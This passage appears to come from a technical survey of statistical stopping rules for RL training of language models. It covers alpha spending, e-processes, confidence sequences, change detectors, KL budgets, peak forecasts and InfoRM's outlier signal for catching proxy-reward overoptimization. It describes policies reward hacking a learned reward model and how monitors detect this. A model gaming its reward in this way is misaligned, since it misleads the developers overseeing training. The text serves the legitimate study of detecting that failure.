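The next table compares three ways of dividing a 2.5% false-alarm budget among looks at checkpoints 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, with each checkpoint graded 800 times per look. The early failure is an invented run whose gold reward has fallen 0.20 below the starting policy's by checkpoint 4. The late decline is the example run's, measured from checkpoint 12 to checkpoint 16.

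| Error allowed at each look | Chance of catching the early failure at checkpoint 4 | Chance of catching the late decline at checkpoint 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% at every look | 92% | 54% |
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 0.9% | 82% | 61% |
| As O'Brien–Fleming spends it | 29% | 61% |

Saving some of the false-alarm budget for later looks helps a little, but saving nearly all of it gains nothing more and makes the rule miss most early failures. A mild tilt towards late looks is therefore reasonable, and an even split is nearly as good. The number of labels matters far more than how the budget is split. Doubling the number of labels raises the even split's chance of catching the late decline from 54% to 89%.

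Trials that watch for harm make a similar choice. A protocol for testing COVID-19 drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, used a threshold of about 2.37 for harm at every look, but thresholds of 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 for benefit at successive looks. Its stated reason was that the trial did not aim to prove harm definitively. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial also used a spending function that was less strict early than O'Brien–Fleming.

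### Several metrics, prompt groups and runs

Developers usually track more than one metric. Suppose a team checks ten metrics at each of five looks, for 50 tests in all, and would stop if any metric declined. With each test at the 2.5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72% if the metrics are independent, and somewhat less if they tend to move together. The team therefore needs to correct for the number of metrics as well as the number of looks. For trials with several endpoints, ICH recommends that the methods for controlling errors across endpoints also account for interim looks.

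Bonferroni's correction allows each of the 50 tests an error rate of 0.05%, so the threshold becomes 3.29 standard errors. Detecting the decline at checkpoint 15 then requires about 1,790 prompts instead of 900. Holm's method refines Bonferroni's by relaxing the threshold after each significant result. This does not help with the decision to stop, because one significant decline is enough to end the run and both methods test the most significant metric at the same threshold. Holm's method can help the team find out afterwards which other metrics declined.

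In fixed-order testing, the team ranks the metrics in advance and tests each at the full 2.5%, but goes on to the next only if the previous test was significant. This works poorly as an alarm because, if overall quality comes first and mathematics second, the team won't test for a decline in mathematics until it has found a significant decline in overall quality. The method works better when the run stops by default. For example, a team might require evidence that overall quality has improved, and then that accuracy has improved, before it releases the next part of the computing budget.

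Pocock advised giving one outcome primary importance and using the others as an informal check. In a training run, the gold reward would be the primary outcome, and only it could stop the run automatically. A fall in another metric would lead the team to read samples or buy more labels. This keeps the full error budget for one test, but it depends on choosing the right metric.

A team can also combine several metrics into one score and test that, but the combined score can hide a loss in one of them. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* gives the example of a score that combines pain, sleep and physical functioning. The score might rise for a sedating drug that improves pain and sleep but worsens physical functioning. Similarly, training against human preferences can raise a combined score by improving chat, even if it weakens mathematics. A combined score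 therefore needs a separate minimum for any ability the team is unwilling to lose.

Dividing the prompts into groups, such as by language or subject, creates more tests and leaves fewer labels for each. If 900 prompts fall into 20 equal groups, each has 45. After a Bonferroni correction for the groups alone, a group's score would have to fall by about 0.45 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, which is more than the entire decline in the example run. Scores for groups this small can reveal a collapse but not gradual overoptimization.

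Parallel runs need a correction only if an alarm in one run can affect the decision about the others. Ten healthy runs, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, have a 22% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If each alarm stops only its own run, the risk for each run is still 2.5%, and no correction is necessary. If one alarm would lead the team to abandon the reward model or the training method for all ten, the relevant error rate is 22%, and the team should divide its allowed false-alarm rate among the runs. If the runs share one set of reference grades, all ten may also raise alarms together because of the same chance error in those grades.

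### The case for leaving the tests uncorrected

Correcting for repeated looks makes real declines harder to detect, so the protection may not always be worth it. *Essential statistical principles* notes that early-stage trials can accept a false-positive rate of 10% or more because a later trial will check the result. A false alarm in training often does even less harm, because the developer can usually resume the run.

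The boundaries also cap the false-alarm rate for a run whose quality has stopped changing, but stopping such a run loses nothing if its quality would have stayed flat. Stopping a run that is still improving loses further gains, but false alarms are much rarer in such runs, even without the boundaries. If quality rises by 0.05 between looks and each comparison has a standard error of 0.05, an uncorrected 2.5% test gives a false alarm at only about 0.15% of looks, or in 3% of runs over 20 looks.

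Quality can level off for a while and then rise again, so a developer who stops during the plateau loses the later gain. People are also likely to learn to ignore a rule that raises a false alarm in 40% of flat runs, including when the decline is real.

Much of this disagreement goes away if an alarm triggers a second test instead of a stop. Suppose the developer looks 20 times and tests at a lenient 5% level each time. After an alarm, the developer pauses the run while raters grade both checkpoints on an equally large set of new prompts, and stops it only if the new grades show a decline at the 2.5% level. In a flat run, the chance of a false stop at each look is 0.05 × 0.025, or 0.125%, which adds up to at most 2.5% over 20 looks. A single test at each look would need a threshold of 3.02 standard errors to give the same guarantee.

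If one uncorrected look would catch a decline 90% of the time, the strict single test catches it 59% of the time and the two-step procedure 85%. On a flat run, the two-step procedure needs an average of one extra batch of labels, which is 5% more than the 20 already used. The second test has to exclude the grades that triggered the alarm, because an alarm is most likely when chance has made those grades misleadingly bad.

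If the policy can act on live services, the developer should cut off its access at the first alarm and then run the second test.

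## Tests that stay valid at every check, and detecting a decline

A trial's stopping boundary limits false alarms only if nobody adds checks because the results are close. But a developer who sees a borderline result will want to buy more labels and check again immediately. Tests that use e-processes, which are running measures of evidence, allow this because their limit on false alarms holds however often the developer checks and whatever the reason for stopping.

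### Betting against the current policy

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain these tests as a betting game. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the current policy is at least as good as the reference checkpoint. Raters compare the two policies' responses to a series of prompts. Before each comparison, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of their money, at even odds, on the current policy losing. If the policy loses L comparisons and wins W, the gambler ends up with

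wealth = (1 + λ)^L × (1 − λ)^W

If the claim is true, the policy is no more likely to lose than to win, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For example, suppose α is 5% and the gambler starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20. No rule for when to quit can make such a game profitable on average, so the average payout is at most $1, and the gambler can collect $20 at most one time in 20. The developer therefore stops the run when the wealth first reaches $20 for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, or $40 for at most 2.5%.

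Against a policy that loses 55% of comparisons, the best fixed stake is 10%. After 330 losses and 270 wins, the wealth is 1.1^330 × 0.9^270, or about 20, so detection takes about 600 comparisons. Against a policy that loses 60%, the best stake is 20% and detection takes about 150 comparisons. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) approximates the average number of comparisons as ln(1/α) divided by the KL divergence between the policy's win–loss probabilities and even odds. The divergence is 0.0050 nats for a 55–45 split and 0.0201 for 60–40.

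The developer does not know the loss rate in advance, so it is easy to choose a bad stake. A 20% stake against a policy that loses 55% of comparisons makes no money in the long run. A 5% stake makes money but needs about 800 comparisons to reach $20. Ramdas and colleagues suggest hedging by splitting the starting money among several stakes. If the gambler puts 25 cents on each of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, the total reaches $20 by the time the best of the four has grown 80-fold. For the same policy, that takes about 875 comparisons on average. The gambler can also adjust the stake as results arrive, as long as each stake depends only on earlier results.

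The same approach works with graded scores. Let D be the current policy's score minus the reference's on one prompt, scaled so that D lies between −1 and 1. Each comparison then multiplies the wealth by 1 − λD.

### Why the policy may change between looks

Ville's inequality requires only that, given all the earlier results, the policy is no more likely to lose the next comparison than to win it. The loss rate can vary from one comparison to the next, so the guarantee still holds if the policy is trained between checks. The developer can also switch to a newer reference checkpoint, as long as they choose it before collecting the labels for the next bets.

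The guarantee fails if the developer reuses prompts, sets a stake after seeing the result, or leaves any result out of the total. A policy that lost on a prompt last time will probably lose on it again, so reusing prompts can produce long losing streaks even if the two policies are equally good overall. Each check therefore needs a fresh random sample of prompts.

An alarm is evidence that the policy was worse than the reference at one or more checks. A temporary dip can cause an alarm, so the developer should see whether the latest labels still show a decline.

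This flexibility reduces the test's power for a given number of labels. In the example run, a test with one planned look needs about 1,400 comparisons for a 90% chance of detecting the decline from checkpoint 10 to checkpoint 15. At the same 2.5% false-alarm rate, an e-process with the best fixed stake needs about 1,900 for the same chance, but it often finishes sooner and uses about 1,000 on average. An e-process suits a developer who can buy labels in small batches. If the developer has already decided the number and size of the looks, a fixed boundary usually detects more declines with the same number of labels.

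Clerico and colleagues show how much the best stakes depend on when an alarm is useful. If the data are normally distributed and only an alarm by a fixed deadline counts, the best test that stays valid at every check never raises one before the deadline, so it is effectively an ordinary test with a single look. If an alarm instead loses value steadily over time, larger stakes are better, but they can lose so much money early that the test never recovers. Against the 55–45 policy, the rule Clerico and colleagues derive no longer guarantees eventual detection if the alarm's value decays on a scale shorter than about 200 comparisons.

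A threshold of 20 may also be stricter than the relative harms of the two errors justify. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) derive a threshold by multiplying the prior odds against the alternative (here, a decline) by the harm of a false alarm, then dividing by the harm of a missed detection. If a developer puts the chance of a decline at 20% and considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold is 4. For the 55–45 policy, the test reaches 4 after about 280 comparisons, but Ville's inequality then limits the false-alarm rate only to 25%.

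### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its stated reliability at one planned look. A confidence sequence provides an interval after every comparison, and in 95% of runs all the intervals contain the true value. Each interval consists of the values that an e-process has not yet ruled out. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives a common formula. In its exact form, the interval around the average of n score differences extends in each direction by

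(1/n) × √((nσ² + ρ) × (2 ln(1/α) + ln(1 + nσ²/ρ)))

Here σ bounds the spread of a single difference, and ρ sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest. With σ = 1, α = 5% and ρ chosen for 900 prompts, the interval after 900 prompts extends 0.10 in each direction, compared with 0.065 for an ordinary interval.

Besides allowing repeated checks, the wider interval limits how large a decline could be. If it runs from −0.03 to +0.17, the developer can rule out a decline of more than 0.03. An e-process that has not reached its threshold cannot rule out such a decline, because it may have too few labels to detect one. If the policy changes between checks, however, the interval estimates the average difference over all checks so far, so it can stay above zero after the current policy has become worse than the reference.

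### Restarting the evidence after early gains

Early gains delay an e-process for the same reason. Suppose the developer of the example run again keeps checkpoint 4 as the reference and collects 800 comparisons at every fourth checkpoint. The gambler always stakes 10%. The table shows the wealth if wins and losses occur at their expected rates, first for a single bet that continues throughout the run and then for one that receives a new $1 before each look.

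| Look at checkpoint | Comparisons the policy loses | Wealth, single bet | Wealth, new $1 at each look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 12 | 42% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 16 | 47% | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 56% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 400 |

By checkpoint 20, the single bet has lost almost all its value. It would need about 6,300 comparisons at that checkpoint for its value to reach 20, whereas a new bet would need about 400. Even with restarts, the test still needs a recent reference, because the policy stays better than checkpoint 4 until about checkpoint 17.

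Two classical methods for detecting a change restart the evidence automatically. Let f be the factor by which the latest comparison multiplies the gambler's money, either 1 + λ or 1 − λ. The running total M then follows one of these rules:

CUSUM: new M = f × max(old M, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: new M = f × (old M + 1)

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", tops the money up to $1 whenever it has fallen below that. Shiryaev–Roberts adds a new $1 before every comparison. Both methods therefore have at least $1 to bet when a decline starts, however well the policy did earlier.

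The classical versions usually require the developer to know how the scores are distributed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, remove this requirement by building both rules from e-processes. They also allow quality to vary before the change as long as it stays on the acceptable side of a limit, which suits a policy that is still improving. In one example, they use the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team over eight seasons, assuming only that the average margin was initially −1 point or worse and that no game's margin exceeded 80 points. The detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version because, at the same threshold, it never signals later than CUSUM.

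### Average time to a false alarm

Change detection usually measures false alarms by the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm when no change has occurred. Shin and colleagues prove that an e-detector with a threshold of A has an average run length of at least A. A trial's error rate is stricter because it caps the probability of any false alarm in the whole study, whereas a detector with a long average run length will still usually raise one if it runs for long enough.

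A developer who knows the length of the run can relate the two measures. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/A. To keep that chance at or below 5% over 4,000 comparisons, the developer would need a threshold of A = 80,000, and detecting a 55–45 policy would take about 2,250 comparisons after the decline.

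Restarting only between looks takes far fewer comparisons, and it is enough because the policy does not change while raters compare responses from one checkpoint. The bound then depends on the number of looks. With five looks and a 5% limit, the threshold is 100 and detection takes about 920 comparisons. With 20 looks, the threshold is 400 and detection takes about 1,200 comparisons, twice as many as with a single bet that happens to start when the decline does. For the four looks in the table, the threshold is 80, and the restarted bet has about an 80% chance of reaching it at checkpoint 20.

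If a run has no planned end, the developer can give each restart a smaller starting sum so that the sums total at most $1. Shin and colleagues note that this caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm, as in a trial. Later restarts begin with less money, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time at which the decline begins.

Saha and Ramdas's own method does not require an acceptable level of quality to be set in advance. It tests for any change from an unknown starting level, so during training it could raise an alarm because the policy had improved. It is better suited to a finished model, whose quality should stay constant.

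### EvalStop's rule of two consecutive falls

Zhang and colleagues considered CUSUM for EvalStop but chose the simpler rule, a limit on the number of bad evaluations, because training platform operators can easily understand it. The table compares this rule with two alternatives in their simulator.

| Rule | Stopped runs that were declining | Declining runs it stopped | Healthy runs it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
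| Two consecutive falls in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Every RL run stops halfway | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Training loss levels off at about the same point in healthy and declining runs, so the comparison supports using an outside evaluation. EvalStop's reported false-positive rate of 1.5% probably understates the risk to RL runs. A rule that stops every RL run halfway should have a false-positive rate of 100%, but the table lists 64.5%. The denominator apparently includes the simulator's other fine-tuning jobs, which EvalStop rarely stops. Among healthy RL runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%. At the highest noise level Zhang and colleagues tried, it would be about 22% instead of the reported 14%.

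EvalStop reduced the share of computing time spent on runs past their peak from 34.5% to 26.9%. It saved more when the platform evaluated runs more often. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with 10% at the default interval of 15% and less than 1% at 30%. A rule that required one fall stopped 127 of the 200 jobs, while a rule that required four falls stopped two jobs.

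All these results come from simulated runs in which healthy policies keep improving. On a plateau with independent errors, the rule has a 52% chance of a false alarm over six evaluations, roughly the number in EvalStop's default schedule, and a 77% chance over ten. The rule treats a drop of 0.001 the same as a drop of 0.1.

On a lasting plateau, these false alarms lose no quality because EvalStop keeps the best-scoring checkpoint. They do more harm when quality is rising too slowly to stand out from the noise. If true quality rises by half the noise's standard deviation between evaluations, any three successive scores have about a 6% chance of falling twice. Over six evaluations, the rule could therefore stop up to 24% of runs that are still improving.

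The rule could also be the first step of a two-step procedure. Two falls in an automatic judge's score would prompt new human comparisons and a new e-process. If the starting sums of all these e-processes total no more than $1, Ville's inequality still limits the chance of a false stop, no matter how often the judge's score falls.

### Applications to language models in 2026

Several works from 2026 apply e-processes to language models, but in each the model's weights stay fixed during the test. Saha and Ramdas support their proofs with simulations. None of this work evaluates an e-process or e-detector on the gold reward of a real RL run.

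*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) covers how to choose settings for a finished model, such as how much randomness to allow in its responses. Farzaneh and Simeone treat each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test and use e-processes to reduce the number of labels needed. They exclude settings that affect training, such as the learning rate, because testing each candidate would require a new training run. A developer deciding when to stop avoids this problem because one run produces all the checkpoints.

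Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, use e-processes to decide how many responses to sample for a prompt. Their method runs a separate bet for each distinct final answer and stops sampling when one bet provides enough evidence that the model gives that answer more than half the time. In tests with five language models, four reward models and four benchmarks, the rate of wrong certifications stayed below the chosen limit. On one mathematics benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model using this method was 8.2 percentage points more accurate than with best-of-n sampling and needed 61.7% fewer samples.

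In this method the reward model sets only the size of the stakes. A poor or hacked reward model makes the test slower but does not raise its false-positive rate. The same approach could work in training, where an automatic judge would set one stake for all the comparisons in a look, and human comparisons would decide the bets. The judge would have to score a separate set of prompts, so that the stake could not depend on the comparisons it applies to. Singh and Chowdhury also point out that their guarantee concerns how often the model gives an answer, and that a confidently mistaken model will quickly certify a wrong answer. An e-process that monitors training likewise inherits any flaw in its gold reward.

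An auditor of a finished system may choose each test case after seeing earlier results, which makes it difficult to keep a test valid. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents e-processes that remain valid under such choices. The auditor tries to show that the system falls below a required accuracy on some group that makes up at least 5% of cases. In tests with science questions and an artificially weakened model, the most powerful version combined restarts with stakes that adapted to earlier results. The auditor needed time to find the weak group, so the useful evidence arrived late, as it does when a policy first improves and then declines. Restarts made little difference with fixed stakes. An auditor who already knew the weak group needed only 15 to 25 cases.

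Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. With the required accuracy set at 83%, the version with restarts and adaptive stakes again detected the failure most often and with the fewest labels, apart from an auditor who knew the weak categories beforehand.

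Sengupta's system comes closest to monitoring a reward during learning. The system is an agent that solves software problems and adapts by changing how often it uses each of several written strategy instructions. It scores the instructions with a small reward model, which it updates as it gains experience. Before the agent adopts an update, a drift check compares the new reward model with a fixed anchor. For each pair of instructions, the check measures how much the new model and the anchor differ in the probability they assign to one instruction being better than the other. An e-process then tests whether the average difference exceeds a set limit. If the e-process reaches its threshold, the agent keeps the previous reward model.

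The anchor should represent real human preferences, but Sengupta had no such data for the software runs and used a neutral anchor that scores every instruction equally. With this anchor, the check limits how strongly the reward model can favour any instruction, whether or not the preference is correct. It could therefore reject an update that brought the reward model closer to human judgment, or pass a harmful update that was small enough.

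The drift check also has to share an error budget with later updates, and Sengupta's schedule can divide that budget among an unlimited number of them. With a total budget of 5%, the first decision gets about 3.1% and the tenth about 0.026%, which raises the wealth threshold from about 33 to about 3,900. Wealth grows exponentially when a bet is going well, so reaching the higher threshold takes only about 2.4 times as long.

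On 52 software problems, the complete system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one base model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the drift check. Sengupta left out a separate gate for changes to the agent's prompts and tools because it took too long to run. Sengupta has also designed but not carried out a plan to train the model's weights on successful attempts, with a similar drift check to guard against a loss of variety. Sengupta proves no new guarantees and only conjectures that the published ones still hold when an agent generates the data used to evaluate it.

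## Stopping without waiting for a measured decline

A developer who tests the gold reward stops only after true quality has measurably fallen. In the example run, that usually means training until about checkpoint 15, five checkpoints past the peak. The developer could stop sooner by using a limit set before the run, a forecast of the peak, a worst-case assumption about the proxy, or a warning sign in the policy's responses. These rules can save computation and sometimes labels, but each depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

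### A KL budget set before the run

The simplest rule stops the run when the KL divergence from the starting policy reaches a fixed limit. Aouad and colleagues ask how large that limit should be when the proxy has learned from M comparisons. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no policy within a KL divergence of K can gain more than

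σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first bound starts from a policy that doesn't depend on the rewards, which gains nothing on average. For any t > 0, a policy within K nats of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, which equals σ√(2K) when t = √(2K)/σ. The second bound uses the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M different responses, and choosing a response that nobody compared gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the best of them exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

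Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. Their method takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair to get a full ranking. For each prompt, it draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random and chooses the highest-ranked. This uses at most K nats, and for large budgets the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The result has the same form when the labels are noisy.

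The recommended budget is therefore about ln(pM) nats. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, that is 12.6 nats. The developer doesn't know p, and at p = 0.01 the budget would be 8.0 nats. The formula is more useful for adjusting a known budget, because ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 nats whatever p is.

Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For larger proxies, √(ln M) was more clearly the best fit.

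These fits describe how high the peak is, but a stopping rule depends on where it occurs. The largest n corresponds to 8.0 nats, so if p were close to 1, the recommended budget would exceed the tested range for any dataset of more than about 3,000 comparisons.

The theorem doesn't predict a decline either. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it harder never lowers the expected gold reward, and the gain levels off. A decline requires a proxy with worse errors, such as a trained reward model that overrates unusual responses. The budget marks the point where further optimization stops being worthwhile, but harm could begin before or after that point.

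A developer also can't apply the 12.6-nat limit directly to RL. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tested policy tilting, which reweights a fixed pool of responses to favour those with high proxy scores. This imitates the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty without training a policy. Actual RL uses far more KL for the same gain, as Gao and colleagues found. In the example run, the gain peaks at 100 nats, so a limit of 12.6 nats would stop training between checkpoints 3 and 4, with 72% of the peak gain. A KL limit for RL has to come from earlier RL runs with similar settings.

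### Choosing n for best-of-n sampling

A fixed limit works better for best-of-n sampling, because n determines the KL divergence exactly and the policy's weights never change. The best-of-n law puts the peak at d = α/(2β). At x times that distance, the gain is x(2 − x) of its peak value. Suppose the peak is at n = 1,000:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 74% |
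| 100 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 97% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 91% |

Missing the peak by a factor of ten in either direction loses 5% or less. Choosing n = 100 also requires 90% fewer samples, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should choose a smaller n.

The developer can test many values of n on one pool of responses. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per prompt and calculated the average gold reward of the winner for each smaller n. With human raters, the developer could save money by grading only the winners at three or four values of n, then confirming the choice on new prompts.

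### Forecasting the peak

In an RL run, the developer can instead estimate the curve from early looks and predict where it will turn. Dividing the RL law by d gives

R/d = α − β ln d

Plotting R/d against ln d therefore gives a straight line with slope −β and intercept α. At each look, raters grade the current policy and the starting policy on the same prompts to measure R. The developer then fits α and β, giving later looks more weight because dividing R by a larger d reduces the noise. The predicted peak in R is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

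A forecast can be useful even when it misses the peak by several checkpoints, because the curve is flat near the top. In the example run, α/β is 3.3, and an error of 0.3 in this ratio moves the predicted peak from checkpoint 10 to 7.4 or 13.5. Stopping at either point loses only 4% to 6% of the peak gain.

An earlier forecast needs more labels. With looks at checkpoints 2, 4 and 6, reducing the standard error of α/β to 0.3 takes about 620 prompts per look, or $7,400 in total at $2 per grade. With looks at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3, it takes about 4,900 prompts per look, or nearly $60,000 in total. The law is also least reliable close to the starting policy.

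These loss estimates assume that the RL law has the right form. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a curve quadratic in d can fit measured data about equally well. A quadratic fitted to the example run's true values at checkpoints 2, 4 and 6 is within 0.03 of each, which is less than the standard error of each look, but it predicts a peak at checkpoint 6 instead of 10. Stopping at checkpoint 6 loses 9% of the gain if the RL law is correct, while continuing to checkpoint 10 loses 42% if the quadratic is correct. A look at checkpoint 8 or 10 would distinguish the two curves much faster than more labels at the same three checkpoints. The forecast is therefore more useful for deciding when to buy labels than for deciding when to stop.

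### Whether the rest of the run is worth its cost

Trial statisticians use forecasts to stop for futility. Conditional power is the probability that a trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumed effect in the remaining patients. Let t be the fraction of the data collected, Z the treatment's current lead in standard errors, and θ the lead expected at the end of the trial under the assumed effect. For a one-sided 2.5% test,

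conditional power = Φ((Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

The answer depends heavily on the assumed effect. Suppose a trial designed for 90% power is half finished, and the treatment leads by 0.5 standard errors.

| Assumption about the remaining patients | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| The treatment works as well as the designers hoped | 51% |
| The trend so far continues exactly | 4% |
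| Any effect is possible, weighted by its fit to the data so far | 11% |

The last row, the predictive probability, averages conditional power over the plausible effects instead of using just one, so it is less sensitive to an overly optimistic original plan or a few unlucky early results. A futility rule stops the trial when the chosen probability falls below a limit, often between 5% and 20%.

A training run needs a different definition of success, such as a later checkpoint beating the current one by at least 0.05. It also needs a different forecast, because extending the recent trend is reasonable when a treatment's effect is constant, but gains shrink during training. The example run gains 0.85 over its first five checkpoints, and a straight line would predict 3.4 by the end instead of 0.61.

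The developer can instead draw many pairs of α and β that are consistent with the looks and calculate the remaining gain for each. The share of pairs with a gain above 0.05 estimates the probability that the true remaining gain exceeds 0.05. With 620 prompts at each of checkpoints 2, 4 and 6, and estimates that equal the true values, this probability is roughly two in three, so the run should continue. The true remaining gain first falls below 0.05 at checkpoint 7, so a futility rule can end a run before any decline begins.

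### Forecasts based on the training reward

Gold labels are expensive, so some researchers forecast the training reward instead. In *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026) used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. GRPO is an RL algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

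All four reward curves had a similar S shape. The reward rose slowly over the first tenth of training and quickly over the second, then levelled off. About 70% to 80% of the improvement came before the plateau, and training beyond 70% to 80% of one pass through the data added almost nothing. *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, puts the cutoff at about 80%.

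The proposed rule compares the average reward r now with its value k steps earlier and at the first step. It stops the run when

(r now − r k steps ago) / (r now − r at the first step) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.02, for example, the run ends once the last k steps have contributed at most 2% of the total improvement. A developer has to choose k and δ, and should not apply the rule during the slow start, when both differences are small and their ratio is mostly noise.

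This rule relies only on the proxy reward. Ghosh and colleagues report neither held-out accuracy nor the error in their early forecasts of the final reward. Their formula for the reward curve, a steady level multiplied by 1 − exp(−t/M^0.3), where t is the training step and M is the model's size, can only rise towards a plateau, so it cannot predict a peak followed by a decline. For mathematics with an accurate answer check, stopping when training reward plateaus is a sensible way to save computation. With a learned reward model, the proxy often keeps rising long after true quality has begun to fall, so the rule would stop too late.

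Even the plateau is hard to forecast from the beginning of a run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that fitting a full S-shaped curve requires a run long enough to show both the steep section and the plateau. The paper fits only the local slope, which is smaller and harder to predict very early in a run or close to saturation.

### Stopping for the worst case

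In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a stopping rule that needs no gold labels during the run and provably avoids a decline in the true reward. Its main input is an upper limit on how much the proxy can differ from the true reward.

The setting is a decision problem with a finite number of states and actions. A policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's expected reward increases steadily as its point moves in that direction. The difference between the proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions.

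Training starts at a point inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, this also raises the true reward. When the point reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it slides along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the true reward. Each further face turns the path more, and the proxy gains less per unit of movement.

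The stopping rule follows from this geometry. Suppose the path is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, and the true reward differs from the proxy by at most θ. The true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of movement is its maximum rate multiplied by cos φ, so the developer should stop when

gain in proxy reward per unit of movement < maximum rate × sin θ

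For θ = 30°, the run stops when the proxy is improving at less than half its maximum rate. If that rate never increases during the run, the rule chooses the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. If the rate does increase at some point, the rule still prevents a decline but may stop at a worse point.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small grid worlds, randomly generated problems and decision trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. Most runs would not have declined even without the rule, so stopping them early lost reward without preventing any harm. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

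The guarantee also depends entirely on θ. The researchers could calculate this angle because they constructed both rewards, but a developer has to estimate it. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the result can be as bad as training without a stopping rule. A language model has too many possible responses to list their frequencies, and no one has shown how to bound θ reliably for a learned reward model. Expert judgments could help estimate θ, but they bring back the cost of gold labels.

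Karwowski and colleagues suggest that once the proxy's gain falls below the threshold, the developer could collect more information about the true reward and continue with a better proxy instead of stopping. This would avoid some of the unnecessary stops, but applying the condition to a language model would still require a usable estimate of the angle.

### Signals inside the reward model

A reward model produces internal representations of each response as well as a score, and these representations may change when a policy starts exploiting the model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model called InfoRM to make such changes easier to see. It compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers, and its training objective favors information that predicts people's preferences and penalizes any other information.

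Before RL begins, the developer runs the starting policy's responses through InfoRM and records the average and spread of these lists. During RL, the procedure is as follows:

1. InfoRM converts each new response into a list of numbers.
2. The developer calculates its Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's average. This distance counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the original responses varied little.
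3. A chi-squared test gives the probability of a distance at least that large among the original responses. The developer flags the response if the probability is below 1%.
4. The share of flagged responses is the outlier measure. It should be about 1% for the starting policy if its lists follow a normal distribution.

In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, GPT-4 identified reward hacking by looking for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content. The responses it flagged were consistently outliers. The outlier measure stayed low early in training, then rose sharply in runs that used an ordinary reward model.

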